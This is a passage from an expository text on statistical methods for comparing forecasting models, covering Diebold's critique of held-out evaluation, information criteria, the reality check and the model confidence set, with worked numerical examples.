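The corrections for estimated parameters all assume that a researcher compares models by holding out part of the data. Diebold disputes this in his 2012 working paper. The *Journal of Business & Economic Statistics* published the final version in January 2015, with comments by Inoue, Wright, Kilian, Patton, and Hansen and Timmermann, and Diebold's one-page reply, *Rejoinder* (2015).

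Diebold complains that he and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, but most later researchers used it to compare models. He accepts some of the blame because, although they compared only forecasts in the body of the 1995 paper, they speculated briefly about comparing models in the closing remarks.

The test became complicated when its purpose changed from comparing forecasts to comparing models. Comparing recorded forecasts requires only the assumption that the loss differences are covariance stationary. To compare models, a researcher has to settle whether they are nested, whether they are linear, how their errors behave, how to estimate them, which estimation window to use, and whether the scoring period is large or small relative to the estimation period. Different answers can require different critical values.

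Diebold's main objection is that holding out data wastes it. If a pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation uses the first 80 of 120 quarters only for estimation, how well each model explains those quarters does not count in the comparison. He argues that the best ways of choosing between models use every observation for both estimation and comparison.

### The F-test and posterior odds

Suppose a researcher fits two linear regressions by least squares to the same 100 observations. The small model has 2 parameters and an in-sample mean squared error, measured on the data used for fitting, of 1.00. The large model adds three predictors, for 5 parameters in total, and its in-sample error is 0.93. Adding predictors never raises the in-sample error of a least-squares regression, so the researcher needs to know whether the 7% reduction is larger than three useless predictors would usually produce.

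The F-test answers this by comparing the reduction per added parameter with the remaining error:

F = [(SSR_S − SSR_L) / q] / [SSR_L / (T − k)]

SSR is the sum of squared residuals of the small (S) or large (L) model, q is the number of added parameters, k is the number of parameters in the large model and T is the number of observations. Here the SSR is 100 for the small model and 93 for the large one, so F = (7/3) / (93/95) = 2.38. The 5% critical value is 2.70 and the p-value is about 0.07, so the test does not reject the small model.

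If the large model is correct and its errors are normal, the F-test is the most powerful of the tests that treat all combinations of the extra coefficients alike. This exact result requires normal errors and linear models. Without them, the full-sample likelihood-ratio, Lagrange multiplier and Wald tests still have the highest possible power against small departures from the null hypothesis in large samples. For smaller samples, Diebold relies on simulations such as those of Kilian and Taylor, which also favoured full-sample tests.

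Bayesian statisticians compare models by their posterior odds, the odds that one model rather than the other generated the data:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two models' marginal likelihoods. A marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed data under a model, averaged over all its parameter values and weighted by the researcher's beliefs before seeing the data. A model with many parameters spreads these weights over many values that fit badly, which lowers its average. The Bayes factor therefore needs no separate penalty for complexity. It also needs no held-out data and works whether or not the models are nested.

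### AIC and SIC

Marginal likelihoods can be hard to calculate. In 1978 Schwarz showed that in large samples the model with the higher one is the model with the lower value of

SIC = k × ln T − 2 ln L

where ln is the natural logarithm and L is the model's likelihood at its estimated parameters. This is the Schwarz information criterion, which many researchers call BIC. The Akaike information criterion differs only in its penalty for parameters:

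AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

For linear regressions with normal errors, ranking models by AIC or SIC is the same as ranking them by their in-sample mean squared error (MSE) times a penalty factor, which is e^(2k/T) for AIC and T^(k/T) for SIC.

| | Small model, 2 parameters | Large model, 5 parameters | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample MSE | 1.00 | 0.93 | Large |
| AIC penalty factor | 1.041 | 1.105 | |
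| AIC | 1.041 | 1.028 | Large |
| SIC penalty factor | 1.096 | 1.259 | |
| SIC | 1.096 | 1.171 | Small |

With 100 observations, three extra parameters have to reduce the MSE by at least 5.8% to lower the AIC and by at least 12.9% to lower the SIC, so the 7% reduction lowers the AIC but not the SIC. With 1,000 observations the thresholds would be 0.6% and 2.1%, so the relative gap between them widens as the sample grows.

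The SIC values also give a rough Bayes factor, which in the example is about 27 to 1 in favour of the small model, although the F-test's p-value of 0.07 looks like mild evidence against it. The two results are compatible because the p-value depends only on how surprising the data would be under the small model, while the Bayes factor also depends on how well the large model predicts them. The approximation acts as if the extra coefficients had a widely spread prior, and a prior concentrated near zero would give odds closer to even.

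Each criterion has a large-sample property that the other lacks. SIC is *consistent*. If the true process is one of a fixed set of candidate models, the probability that it has the lowest SIC approaches 100% as the sample grows. AIC is *efficient*. Roughly, if the true process is more complicated than every candidate and the researcher considers larger models as data accumulate, the models with the lowest AIC approximate the process as well as the best candidates do. Diebold cites work by Yang suggesting that no procedure can have both properties. He considers consistency less valuable, because the true process is surely never among the models that economists consider.

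These criteria choose a model but don't test whether its advantage could be luck. In 1989, Vuong proposed a full-sample significance test for this. Its null hypothesis is that two models, nested or not, are equally close to the true process, where closeness is measured by the average log-likelihood each can achieve. The model confidence set, discussed in the next section, can extend this idea to many models.

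### Predictive least squares

Diebold asks whether any procedure that uses held-out data can match these criteria, and finds that one, predictive least squares, partly does. It is an ordinary pseudo-out-of-sample evaluation with an expanding window, except that the researcher chooses the model with the lowest average squared forecast error instead of running a significance test.

Wei proved in 1992 that predictive least squares is consistent. This is because estimating parameters increases forecast errors, which penalizes larger models. Estimating k parameters from t observations adds about k/t times the error variance to the expected squared error of the next forecast. If scoring starts early in the sample, these additions sum to a penalty that grows like k × ln T, as the SIC penalty does.

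Diebold sees no reason to prefer predictive least squares to SIC. Both are consistent, SIC is easier to compute, and he expects SIC to do better in finite samples because it uses all the data. Wei also did not show that predictive least squares is efficient, a property Diebold values more than consistency.

### What Diebold would still use held-out data for

Diebold would still use pseudo-out-of-sample comparisons for one purpose, to show how models did in particular historical periods. If a full-sample test finds that one model is better, a plot of the two models' forecast errors over time may show that its whole advantage came from recessions. He cites Rapach and colleagues, who used pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions.

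His caveat from the first section, that an accurate replay needs the data as they stood at each date, applies to most macroeconomic series but not to financial prices, which nobody revises. Using the original figures also complicates the tests. Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, developed a theory that allows for revisions, and in most of their simulations the resulting tests had reasonable size and power.

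Diebold softened his position slightly between the two versions. In the working paper he rejected the hunch that testing on held-out data is the only, the best or "even a 'good' way" to guard against overfitting (fitting chance features of one sample). In the 2015 abstract he added "necessarily" before "good" and described the method as useful for "certain tasks", perhaps most notably comparing forecasts during particular historical episodes.

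### How much power a split costs

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, give the most precise account of what is lost by holding out data. They studied regressions re-estimated on an expanding window and scored by squared error. For nested models the usual statistic is MSE-F, the sum of the loss differences divided by the error variance. They proved that in large samples MSE-F is almost the same as a difference between two Wald statistics, even though it is computed from dozens of separate estimates.

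For a single coefficient, a Wald statistic is the squared estimate divided by its estimated variance, and a test at the 5% level rejects a zero coefficient when it exceeds 3.84. With one-step forecasts and errors of constant variance, the result is

MSE-F ≈ W(full sample) − W(initial sample) + q × ln ρ

where q is the number of extra predictors and ρ is the share of the data in the initial estimation sample. The last term is negative, since ρ is below 1.

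Suppose a researcher tests one extra predictor and reserves the first half of the data for estimation, so the last term is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The table shows two data sets with the same full-sample evidence. The 5% critical value for MSE-F with this split is about 1.56.

| | W, first half | W, full sample | MSE-F | Full-sample test rejects? | MSE-F test rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence arrives late | 1 | 6 | 4.31 | Yes | Yes |
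| Evidence arrives early | 4 | 6 | 1.31 | Yes | No |

The out-of-sample test therefore measures only the evidence that arrives after the split. If the predictor's effect is constant over time, discarding the earlier evidence makes no sense.

The loss of power increases with the share of data in the initial sample. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that raising ρ from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces power as much as discarding about 42% of the observations. Starting to score earlier therefore preserves power, but their theory requires an initial sample large enough to give stable estimates. The approximation was good in simulations with 200 observations, where the correlation between MSE-F and the Wald expression was at least 0.92 across six designs and ten split points.

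Their formulas also imply that, unlike predictive least squares, choosing a model by splitting the sample in the middle is not consistent. If the extra predictor is useless, MSE-F is positive in about 21% of samples, however large they are. A researcher who picks the model with the lower forecast error will choose the useless predictor that often.

In the blog post *On the Wastefulness of (Pseudo-) Out-of-Sample Predictive Model Comparisons*, Diebold (2013) read the result as showing that such comparisons have a "high cost" and no extra benefit, at least in the settings that Hansen and Timmermann studied. Inoue and Kilian had made a similar point about power earlier. Hansen and Timmermann drew a narrower conclusion. They advise against out-of-sample tests of whether coefficients are zero, but say a researcher might still use them out of interest in forecasting performance after estimation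 or concern about data mining.

### Protection against data mining

Two months after his blog post on wastefulness, Diebold wrote that split-sample comparisons "appear to be harder to trick" by data mining, meaning trying many specifications and reporting the one that works best. He credited Peter Hansen for the point and called it "potentially a very big deal".

Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, explain why. Suppose the outcome is pure noise with a variance of 1, so the true model always forecasts zero, and a researcher fits a regression with k useless predictors. On the data used for fitting, the regression's sum of squared errors is on average k lower than the true model's. On a new sample of the same size, it is on average k higher, because the fitted coefficients are noise. These two gaps add up to 2k, which is why AIC's penalty is 2k.

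They then simulated a search, using 50 observations and 100,000 runs:

1. Generate an outcome of pure noise and a pool of unrelated candidate regressors.
2. Fit every model that uses exactly k of them, with k from 1 to 4.
3. Record whether the best model's sum of squared errors is below the true model's by more than a fixed margin. The margin is the 5% critical value of the chi-squared distribution, 3.84 for k = 1 and 9.49 for k = 4.
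4. Do the same out of sample, with coefficients estimated from a separate sample.

With a pool of 25 regressors, the best model beat the true model by the margin in more than 70% of in-sample searches, for every k. This happened far less often out of sample. With four regressors per model, the out-of-sample chance reached 5% only once the pool had 20 candidates, which allows 4,845 different models. In sample, a single model was enough for a 5% chance.

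The protection is weaker for simpler models. With one regressor per model, their formulas give a useless predictor a 5% chance of looking convincing in sample and about a 0.6% chance out of sample. If a researcher tries 25 useless predictors one at a time, the chance that at least one looks convincing is about 72% in sample and 15% out of sample.

Hansen and Timmermann point out that the protection against data mining depends on using standard critical values. This protection comes from the same downward shift that makes the Diebold-Mariano test reject too rarely in nested comparisons. The Clark-West adjustment removes that shift, and so removes much of the protection.

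A calculation with the formulas from their comment suggests that a stricter full-sample test could do the same job, at least for a single predictor. Suppose a researcher has 100 observations, estimates the coefficient on 50 of them and scores its forecasts of the other 50. A useless predictor passes the 3.84 margin in 0.6% of samples. A Wald test on all 100 observations has the same error rate if its critical value is 7.4 instead of 3.84. If the predictor instead has an effect three times as large as the standard error in 50 observations, the split comparison detects it in about 76% of samples and the stricter full-sample test in about 94%.

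Both tests are equally resistant to data mining here, because they have the same false-positive rate for each useless predictor. The full-sample test makes better use of the data. A sceptical reader can also apply the higher critical value to any published full-sample result, without knowing how many models the researcher tried. The split's remaining advantages are that it imposes the stricter standard automatically and that the standard becomes stricter as models grow. Neither method protects completely against data mining, and Diebold notes that making a test robust to it in finite samples requires simulating the search itself.

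### Searching over the split

Holding out data also lets the researcher search over where to split the sample, a choice the full-sample criteria don't involve. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, showed that choosing the split after looking at the results can cause very large size distortions. In their comment they report that for simple linear regressions this can more than quadruple the rejection rate of a nominal 5% test.

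Choosing an estimation window creates the same problem. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list exchange-rate studies with windows of 42, 45, 59, 93, 104, 120, 128 and 216 observations, and note that most studies report results for only one size. They warn that a researcher who tries several sizes and reports the best will find predictive ability too often, and that one who tries a single size may miss predictive ability that appears only with a shorter or longer window.

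Inoue and Rossi propose computing the test statistic for every window size in a range and then using either the largest value or the average, with critical values that allow for the search. They recommend a range from 15% to 85% of the sample, fixed in advance so that researchers can't also search over ranges. When they applied the method to exchange-rate models, they found much stronger evidence of predictability than earlier studies had. In several cases, economic models beat the no-change forecast only with short windows, which they think may reflect relationships that change over time.

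Diebold observes that such methods reduce power further. That loss is reasonable if a researcher searched over windows, but one who has a good reason for a single window and states it before looking at the results does not need these methods.

Hansen and Timmermann end their comment by recommending that researchers report both in-sample and out-of-sample results. If a model forecasts well out of sample but fits poorly in sample, its forecasting success is more likely to be spurious. The Wald result supports this for nested regressions. Since W for the initial sample cannot be negative, a high MSE-F requires a high W for the full sample, apart from approximation error. If the two statistics disagree sharply, a stable relationship probably doesn't explain the results.

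### Parameters or performance after estimation

Much of the disagreement disappears once the researcher's question is clear. If the question is whether unemployment contains any information about inflation, the hypothesis is about a coefficient, and Diebold's argument is hard to rebut. Hansen and Timmermann agree with him on this point.

A test of the coefficient is not enough to tell which model will forecast better after estimation. In the inflation-target example, a full-sample test will detect the true average miss of 0.1 given enough data, but the small model forecasts better when the large one has only 50 quarters for estimation. Hansen and Timmermann therefore defend out-of-sample comparisons for studying forecast accuracy, and quote a textbook by Stock and Watson that calls out-of-sample performance the "ultimate test of a forecasting model".

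A flaw in this defence is that AIC is also meant to measure performance after estimation. Its penalty accounts for both in-sample overfitting and the expected loss of accuracy on new data from estimation error. Adding one parameter lowers the AIC only if its t-statistic exceeds about 1.41 in absolute value.

AIC also assesses models estimated on the full sample, which is the sample the forecaster will use. A held-out comparison estimates them on shorter samples, which can put a larger model at a disadvantage. Suppose there are 120 quarters and the researcher scores the last 40 with an expanding window. The estimates then use 80 to 119 quarters, and the large model's expected squared error averages 1.0102 over the scoring period, slightly above the small model's 1.01. For the next real forecast, which can use all 120 quarters, the large model's expected squared error is 1.0083, which makes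 it the better choice.

Neither method is reliable when the effect is this small. In this example AIC would choose the large model in only about 38% of samples, although that model is the better one for quarter 121.

Later evidence suggests that splitting the sample hurts forecasting as well as tests of coefficients. Diebold (2017) welcomed a paper by Hirano and Wright that compared ways of selecting predictors, estimating the model and then forecasting with it. They concentrated on predictors too weak for even a large sample to detect reliably. For many predictor strengths, selecting by out-of-sample error or by a split sample led to poor forecasts when done in the usual way. Both methods did well when combined with *bagging*, which repeats the whole procedure on many resampled versions of the data and averages the results, or with a simulation method that Hirano and Wright designed to reduce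 the noise. Their results suggest that held-out data can help in choosing a forecasting model, but that a single pass through a single split is a poor way to use them.

### Relationships that change

The full-sample criteria are weakest when a relationship changes during the sample. Suppose a predictor with mean zero and variance 1 has a coefficient of 0.5 over the first 80 of 120 quarters and no effect over the last 40. The errors have variance 1, and the rival model always forecasts zero.

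| Comparison | Always zero | With the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| AIC, all 120 quarters | 1.167 | 1.073 |
| SIC, all 120 quarters | 1.167 | 1.099 |
| Expected squared forecast error, last 40 quarters, expanding window | 1.00 | 1.18 |

The first two rows leave out sampling noise. Both criteria favour the predictor, because its average usefulness over thirty years outweighs its failure in the last ten. The out-of-sample comparison shows the failure. A forecaster who cares about the next quarter and has no reason to expect the old relationship to return should rely on the out-of-sample result.

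Hansen and Timmermann give this kind of instability as a main reason for out-of-sample comparisons, which can show when a method works and when it fails. Inoue's *Comment* (2015) cites research on regression coefficients that drift over time and on forecasting during structural change. Diebold does not really disagree, since he reserves held-out data for studying particular periods. He also says that researchers had only begun to develop full-sample comparisons that allow for structural change.

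Still, full-sample methods can detect a change if the researcher looks for one. In the example, a test for a break at quarter 80 would give a t-statistic of about 2.6. But this test requires knowing the date, and searching over possible dates would require a higher critical value. A split sample can also miss a change. If the break had come in quarter 40 and the researcher had scored the last 40 quarters with a rolling window of 40, both the estimates and the scores would come from the new regime. The comparison would correctly favour the zero forecast for future use, but would not explain why the predictor once worked.

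### Forecasts without a usable likelihood

AIC and SIC require a likelihood and a number of parameters, and researchers have neither for forecasts from surveys, market prices or companies' proprietary models. Diebold and Mariano wrote their test for these recorded forecasts, which researchers can score without splitting any data.

Machine-learning models lie in between. The researcher knows the model, but the number of parameters may be a poor measure of its tendency to overfit. LASSO, for example, shrinks many coefficients to exactly zero, and other penalties keep coefficients close to zero without removing them. The large-sample theory behind both criteria also assumes that parameters are few relative to the data, but a neural network can have more parameters than observations. With 1,000 parameters and 100 observations, the AIC factor would be e^20, or about 485 million, which is meaningless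 as a measure of how such a network forecasts.

The loss function can also rule out the standard formulas. Multiplying the in-sample MSE by a penalty is appropriate for squared-error loss, but not for the loss function of a hospital that loses far more from ordering too little vaccine than from ordering too much. In principle a researcher could derive a full-sample penalty for the hospital's loss function, but using that function to score held-out forecasts is much simpler.

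In such cases held-out data are usually the only practical basis for a comparison, but Diebold's objections still apply to how they are used. The power lost by holding out data is a reason not to treat a failure to reject as evidence that two methods are equally accurate, especially when the scoring period is short. The risk of searching over splits and windows is a reason to fix both before looking at any scores.

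## Comparing several models on average loss

The Diebold-Mariano test compares two forecasts, but researchers often have many more. Comparing every pair of ten models takes 45 tests. If all ten models were equally accurate and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection at the 5% level (the family-wise error rate) would be 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%.

The 45 tests are not independent, because they all draw on the same ten average losses. If these averages are independent of each other and equally noisy, the family-wise error rate is about 63%. False rejections also tend to come in groups, because a model that was lucky over the scoring period will appear to beat several others at once. These wins are not independent evidence that the model is better.

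A table of pairwise tests can also be hard to interpret. Suppose models A, B and C have average losses of 1.00, 1.15 and 1.30 over 200 forecasts, and their losses are independent with a variance of 1. The standard error of each difference is then √(2/200) = 0.1. Ignoring signs, the statistic is 1.5 for A against B and for B against C, and 3.0 for A against C. The tests find a significant difference between A and C but not between B and either of them, so a reader cannot tell whether to group B with A or with C.

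### Bonferroni and Holm corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m, so at the 5% level the researcher rejects a null hypothesis only if its p-value is at most 0.05/m. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × 0.05/m = 5%, regardless of how the tests depend on one another.

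Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each rejection. The researcher sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The table shows both corrections for five new models, each tested against the model in current use.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Rejects? | Holm threshold | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
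| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.0100 | Yes |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | No | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | No | 0.0167 | No |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | No | 0.0250 | No |
| 0.240 | 0.010 | No | 0.0500 | No |

Without a correction, four of the five results would count as significant.

Holm's procedure also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. Suppose 3 of the 5 null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first tests a true one, it has rejected at most the 2 false ones, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that at least one of the 3 true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm's procedure rejects everything that Bonferroni rejects and sometimes more, so Bonferroni's only advantage is simplicity.

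Both corrections reduce power. With 45 tests, the Bonferroni correction raises the critical value from 1.96 to 3.26. If a real difference has an expected test statistic of 3, the chance of detecting it falls from 85% to 40%. Restoring it to 85% takes about twice as many forecasts.

Part of this loss of power is unnecessary when the tests are strongly correlated, as they usually are when similar models forecast the same outcomes. If all 45 tests always gave the same result, they would be equivalent to one test and need no correction. The Bonferroni and Holm corrections do not use this correlation, whereas the methods below estimate it from the data.

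### One test for all the models

Mariano and Preve (2012), in *Statistical tests for multiple forecast comparison*, extended the Diebold-Mariano test to three or more models. The null hypothesis is that all of them have the same expected loss. Borup and Thyrsgaard (2017), in *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods*, set out the general form of the statistic:

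1. Put the models in any order and take the loss difference between each model and the next. Ten models give nine series of loss differences.
2. Average each series over the T forecasts and collect the averages in a vector, d̄.
3. Estimate the matrix Σ, which holds the variances of the series and their covariances with one another, allowing for autocorrelation where necessary.
4. Compute S = T × d̄′ Σ⁻¹ d̄.

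Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of Σ, does for several series what dividing by the variance does for one. With only two models, S is the square of the Diebold-Mariano statistic. In large samples under the null hypothesis, S follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are series. The 5% critical value is 5.99 for three models (two series) and 16.92 for ten (nine series).

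For models A, B and C above, the two average differences are both −0.15. Each series of differences has a variance of 2, and their covariance is −1 because B's loss is subtracted in one and added in the other. This gives S = 9.0, so the test rejects equal accuracy. Ordering the models A, C, B changes the averages to −0.30 and 0.15, but S is still 9.0. The order never affects S because the new differences are always linear combinations of the old ones, such as A − C = (A − B) + (B − C), and the resulting changes in d̄ and Σ cancel.

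Mariano and Preve found in simulations that the test had reasonable size in large samples but rejected too often in moderate ones. Their correction removed only part of the excess. The main difficulty is estimating Σ, which has 45 separate variances and covariances for ten models. Even if the loss differences are normal and independent over time, a nominal 5% test with 40 forecasts rejects a true null hypothesis in about 7% of samples for three models and about 19% for ten. In this simple case, Hotelling's T² distribution gives exact critical values, and Mariano and Preve suggest trying it or a bootstrap.

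The test also does not work for nested models that coincide at their ideal parameter values, because Σ then has no inverse. Borup and Thyrsgaard avoid this by keeping the estimation window finite, as Giacomini and White do. They also provide a conditional version and two adjustments for small samples.

A rejection shows only that the models are not all equally accurate. Finding out which ones differ requires further tests.

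### Testing against a benchmark

Researchers often only want to know whether any new model beats a benchmark, such as a no-change forecast. If the benchmark is forecast A, a positive average loss difference favours the new model. Trying many models and keeping the best is a form of data mining, which the previous section described.

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, proposed a test that allows for this search. The null hypothesis is that even the best of the new models has no advantage over the benchmark. The test works as follows:

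1. Compute the average loss difference for every model and multiply it by √T. The largest value is the test statistic.
2. Draw a new sample of dates in blocks of consecutive periods, with replacement. Use the same dates for all models, which preserves the correlation between them.
3. Recompute each model's average on the new sample and subtract its original average, so that no model has a true advantage in the artificial data. Multiply by √T and keep the largest value.
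4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of artificial maxima that exceed the actual statistic.

The researcher does not have to re-estimate the models on each new sample if the scoring period is short relative to the estimation period, or if the models are fitted and scored with the same loss function.

White applied the test to daily returns on the S&P 500 stock index. Each of the 3,654 models used a different combination of three predictors, drawn from 29 indicators of the kind that traders compute from past prices. The benchmark forecast was the average past return. The table shows the best model on each of two measures over 758 days, from June 1991 to May 1994.

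| Measure | Best model | Benchmark | p-value ignoring the search | Reality check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.006373 | 0.006410 | 0.107 | 0.367 |
| Days with the direction right | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.004 | 0.204 |

Taken alone, the best model for direction has a p-value of 0.0036, which would be strong evidence that these indicators predict returns. That evidence disappears after correcting for the search over 3,654 models. A Bonferroni correction multiplies 0.0036 by 3,654 and gives a p-value of 1. The reality check gives 0.204, roughly what 63 independent tests would produce, because the models share predictors and make similar forecasts.

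The correction covers only the models included in it. If a researcher tries 200 models and includes only the best 10 in the calculation, the p-value is still too small. White points out that researchers can extend each other's searches without sharing their models if they share the running maximum, the artificial maxima and the details of the resampling. Few published studies could supply these for every model the researchers tried.

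### How poor models weaken the reality check

Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, showed that adding poor and irrelevant models to the comparison can greatly reduce the power of the reality check. One reason is that step 3 treats every model as exactly as good as the benchmark, even if it is obviously worse. The other is that the averages are not divided by their standard errors, so the noisiest model can dominate the artificial maxima.

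Suppose there are 100 forecasts. A good model has an average loss difference of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so its contribution to step 1 is √100 × 0.2 = 2. A terrible model has an average of −2 with a standard deviation of 5. Assume the two series are independent of each other and over time.

| Version of the test | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Good model alone | 0.023 |
| Reality check with both models | 0.36 |
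| Both models, averages divided by their standard errors | 0.045 |
| Same, but without treating the terrible model as equal to the benchmark | 0.023 |

In the reality check, the terrible model's artificial values are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, so they exceed 2 in about 34% of samples. Including a model that nobody would use therefore removes the evidence for the good one.

Hansen's test for superior predictive ability, published in 2005, makes both changes. It uses the largest *t*-statistic instead of the largest average. It also leaves a model's average in place if its *t*-statistic is below −√(2 ln ln T), which is −1.75 for 100 forecasts, so a clearly inferior model almost never produces the artificial maximum. The cut-off moves away from zero as the sample grows, though very slowly, so a model exactly as good as the benchmark still counts in large samples. Hansen advises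 against using the reality check in its original form.

Corradi and colleagues have extended the test to models that may overlap with the benchmark, by adding a separate random perturbation to each comparison.

### Finding every model that beats the benchmark

A rejection by either test shows that at least one model beats the benchmark, but the researcher may want to know which others do. In 2005, Romano and Wolf proposed a stepwise procedure for this:

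1. Bootstrap the largest statistic across all models, as in the reality check, to find a critical value. Reject the null hypothesis for every model whose own statistic exceeds it.
2. Remove those models and bootstrap the largest statistic across the rest. The new critical value is usually lower, since the maximum of fewer values tends to be smaller.
3. Continue until there are no new rejections.

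With ten models and independent *t*-statistics, the one-sided 5% critical value is 2.57. If the stepwise procedure rejects four null hypotheses, the critical value for the remaining six is 2.39, so it rejects the null hypothesis for a model with a statistic of 2.45 at the second step but not the first. Like Holm's procedure, the stepwise procedure controls the family-wise error rate, but it also uses the correlation between models. Dividing the averages by their standard errors, as in Hansen's test, makes it less sensitive to differences in noise.

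These tests assume that the researcher chose the benchmark independently of the scores. The Canadian inflation study from the first section did not meet this assumption, and a benchmark picked for its low error is harder to beat. When there is no natural benchmark, a researcher could use each of m models as the benchmark in turn, running each test at a significance level of 0.05/m. But Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) note in *The Model Confidence Set* that using such small levels greatly reduces power.

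### The model confidence set

Hansen and colleagues proposed a method that needs no benchmark. It starts with all the candidate models and removes the worst until the remaining ones are statistically indistinguishable:

1. Test the null hypothesis that all models in the current set have the same expected loss.
2. If the test does not reject, stop. The current set is the model confidence set.
3. If it rejects, remove the model with the worst result and return to step 1.

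The usual test subtracts the average loss over the current set from each model's average loss and divides the difference by its standard error. The largest of these values is the test statistic, and the model with that value is the one to remove. Another version uses the largest absolute Diebold-Mariano statistic among all pairs of models. Both need a bootstrap because the distribution of a maximum depends on how the models' losses are correlated.

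A joint test like the one by Mariano and Preve could serve in step 1. But a rejection would not show which model to remove, as Hansen and colleagues note, because several small differences can together cause it.

Each model also gets its own p-value, which is the largest p-value among the tests up to and including the one that would remove it. Suppose six models leave in the order A to F:

| Model | p-value of the test before its removal | Model's own p-value | In the 95% set? | In the 90% set? |
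|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | No |
| B | 0.04 | 0.04 | No | No |
| C | 0.02 | 0.04 | No | No |
| D | 0.08 | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |

Model C has a p-value of 0.04 rather than 0.02 because the procedure can remove it only after removing B. The last remaining model has a p-value of 1 by convention, since it is always as good as itself.

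Running many tests in sequence normally leads to more false rejections. With enough data, however, this procedure removes all the inferior models before it might remove a best one. Once only equally good models remain, a test at the 5% level wrongly rejects their equality in 5% of samples. If it does not reject, the procedure stops. The final set therefore contains all the best models with a probability of at least 95% in large samples. If there is a single best model, this probability approaches 100%, because the procedure never removes the last model.

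The method also works on the full-sample criteria described in the previous section, such as AIC and SIC, and shows how uncertain it is to choose the model with the lowest value. With two models and independent observations, Vuong's test can serve as the test of equality. Hansen and colleagues applied the method with these criteria to 25 regressions that explain the US central bank's interest rate from 1979 to 2006. It ruled out almost none of them except those that omitted the previous quarter's interest rate. A model that used only that rate stayed in the set, as did models with inflation and various measures of economic activity.

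### Reading a model confidence set

A 90% model confidence set is comparable to a 90% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study on many samples, at least 90% of their sets would contain the best model or models among the candidates, as judged by the chosen loss function. The models in a set are not necessarily good or equally accurate, and a model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best.

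When the data contain little information, the tests have low power, so the procedure stops early and the set is large. Hansen and colleagues simulated 250 forecasts from models whose expected losses were evenly spaced between the best and the worst. The table gives the average number of models in the 90% set, with the gap between best and worst measured in standard deviations of a model's loss.

| Gap between best and worst | 10 models, uncorrelated losses | 10 models, correlation 0.95 | 100 models, uncorrelated losses | 100 models, correlation 0.95 |
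|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| 0.32 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 59.9 | 15.0 |
| 1.26 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.53 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 8.8 | 2.1 |

Correlation between losses helps because the procedure works on loss differences. If two losses each have a variance of 1, their difference has a variance of 2 when they are uncorrelated and 0.1 when their correlation is 0.95. When there was a single best model, the set contained it in at least 97% of samples. When all the models were equally good, the set contained all of them in about 88% of samples, slightly below the nominal 90%.

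An application to US inflation forecasts shows the effect of weak data. In an earlier period, when inflation was volatile and persistent, the set contained relatively few models. In a later period, inflation was smooth and the data contained little information about which forecast was best. Even so, a forecast that repeated the previous month's inflation was outside the set in both periods. A forecast that repeated the past year's inflation had the lowest mean squared error in the later period. This difference explained why two well-known studies had disagreed about whether models based on unemployment and other measures of economic activity could beat a no-change forecast. One had used the monthly version as its benchmark and the other the yearly version.

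Nested models cause the same problems here as in the Diebold-Mariano test. Hansen and colleagues point out that a rolling window avoids some of them, and that otherwise step 1 needs a test with the right size for nested models.

The best set may also change over time. Borup and Thyrsgaard built sets of methods for forecasting the variance of S&P 500 returns, using market conditions to predict which methods would do better next. In normal conditions, one standard method was consistently in the best set until the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed, and never afterwards. Some other methods were indistinguishable on average but gained their advantages over simpler models in different market conditions. A single model confidence set for the whole period would not show these patterns.

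### Performance on financial risk forecasts

In *Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts*, Bauer (2025) simulated how the Diebold-Mariano test and the model confidence set perform on value-at-risk forecasts. As explained in the section on checking the loss differences, only the rare days with large losses show that a forecast is too optimistic.

In one experiment, daily returns had changing volatility and heavier tails than the normal distribution. One forecaster knew the true process, and the other got the volatility right but assumed normal tails. The table shows how often a two-sided 5% Diebold-Mariano test rejected equal accuracy in favour of each forecaster.

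| Days | 1% value-at-risk: favours true model | 1%: favours normal tails | 10% value-at-risk: favours true model | 10%: favours normal tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 26.9% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 47.6% | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 8.6% | 0.8% | 72.7% | 0.0% |

With one year of data and a 1% significance level, a significant result was about 20 times as likely to favour the wrong model as the right one. Even with ten years of data, the test seldom identified the right model.

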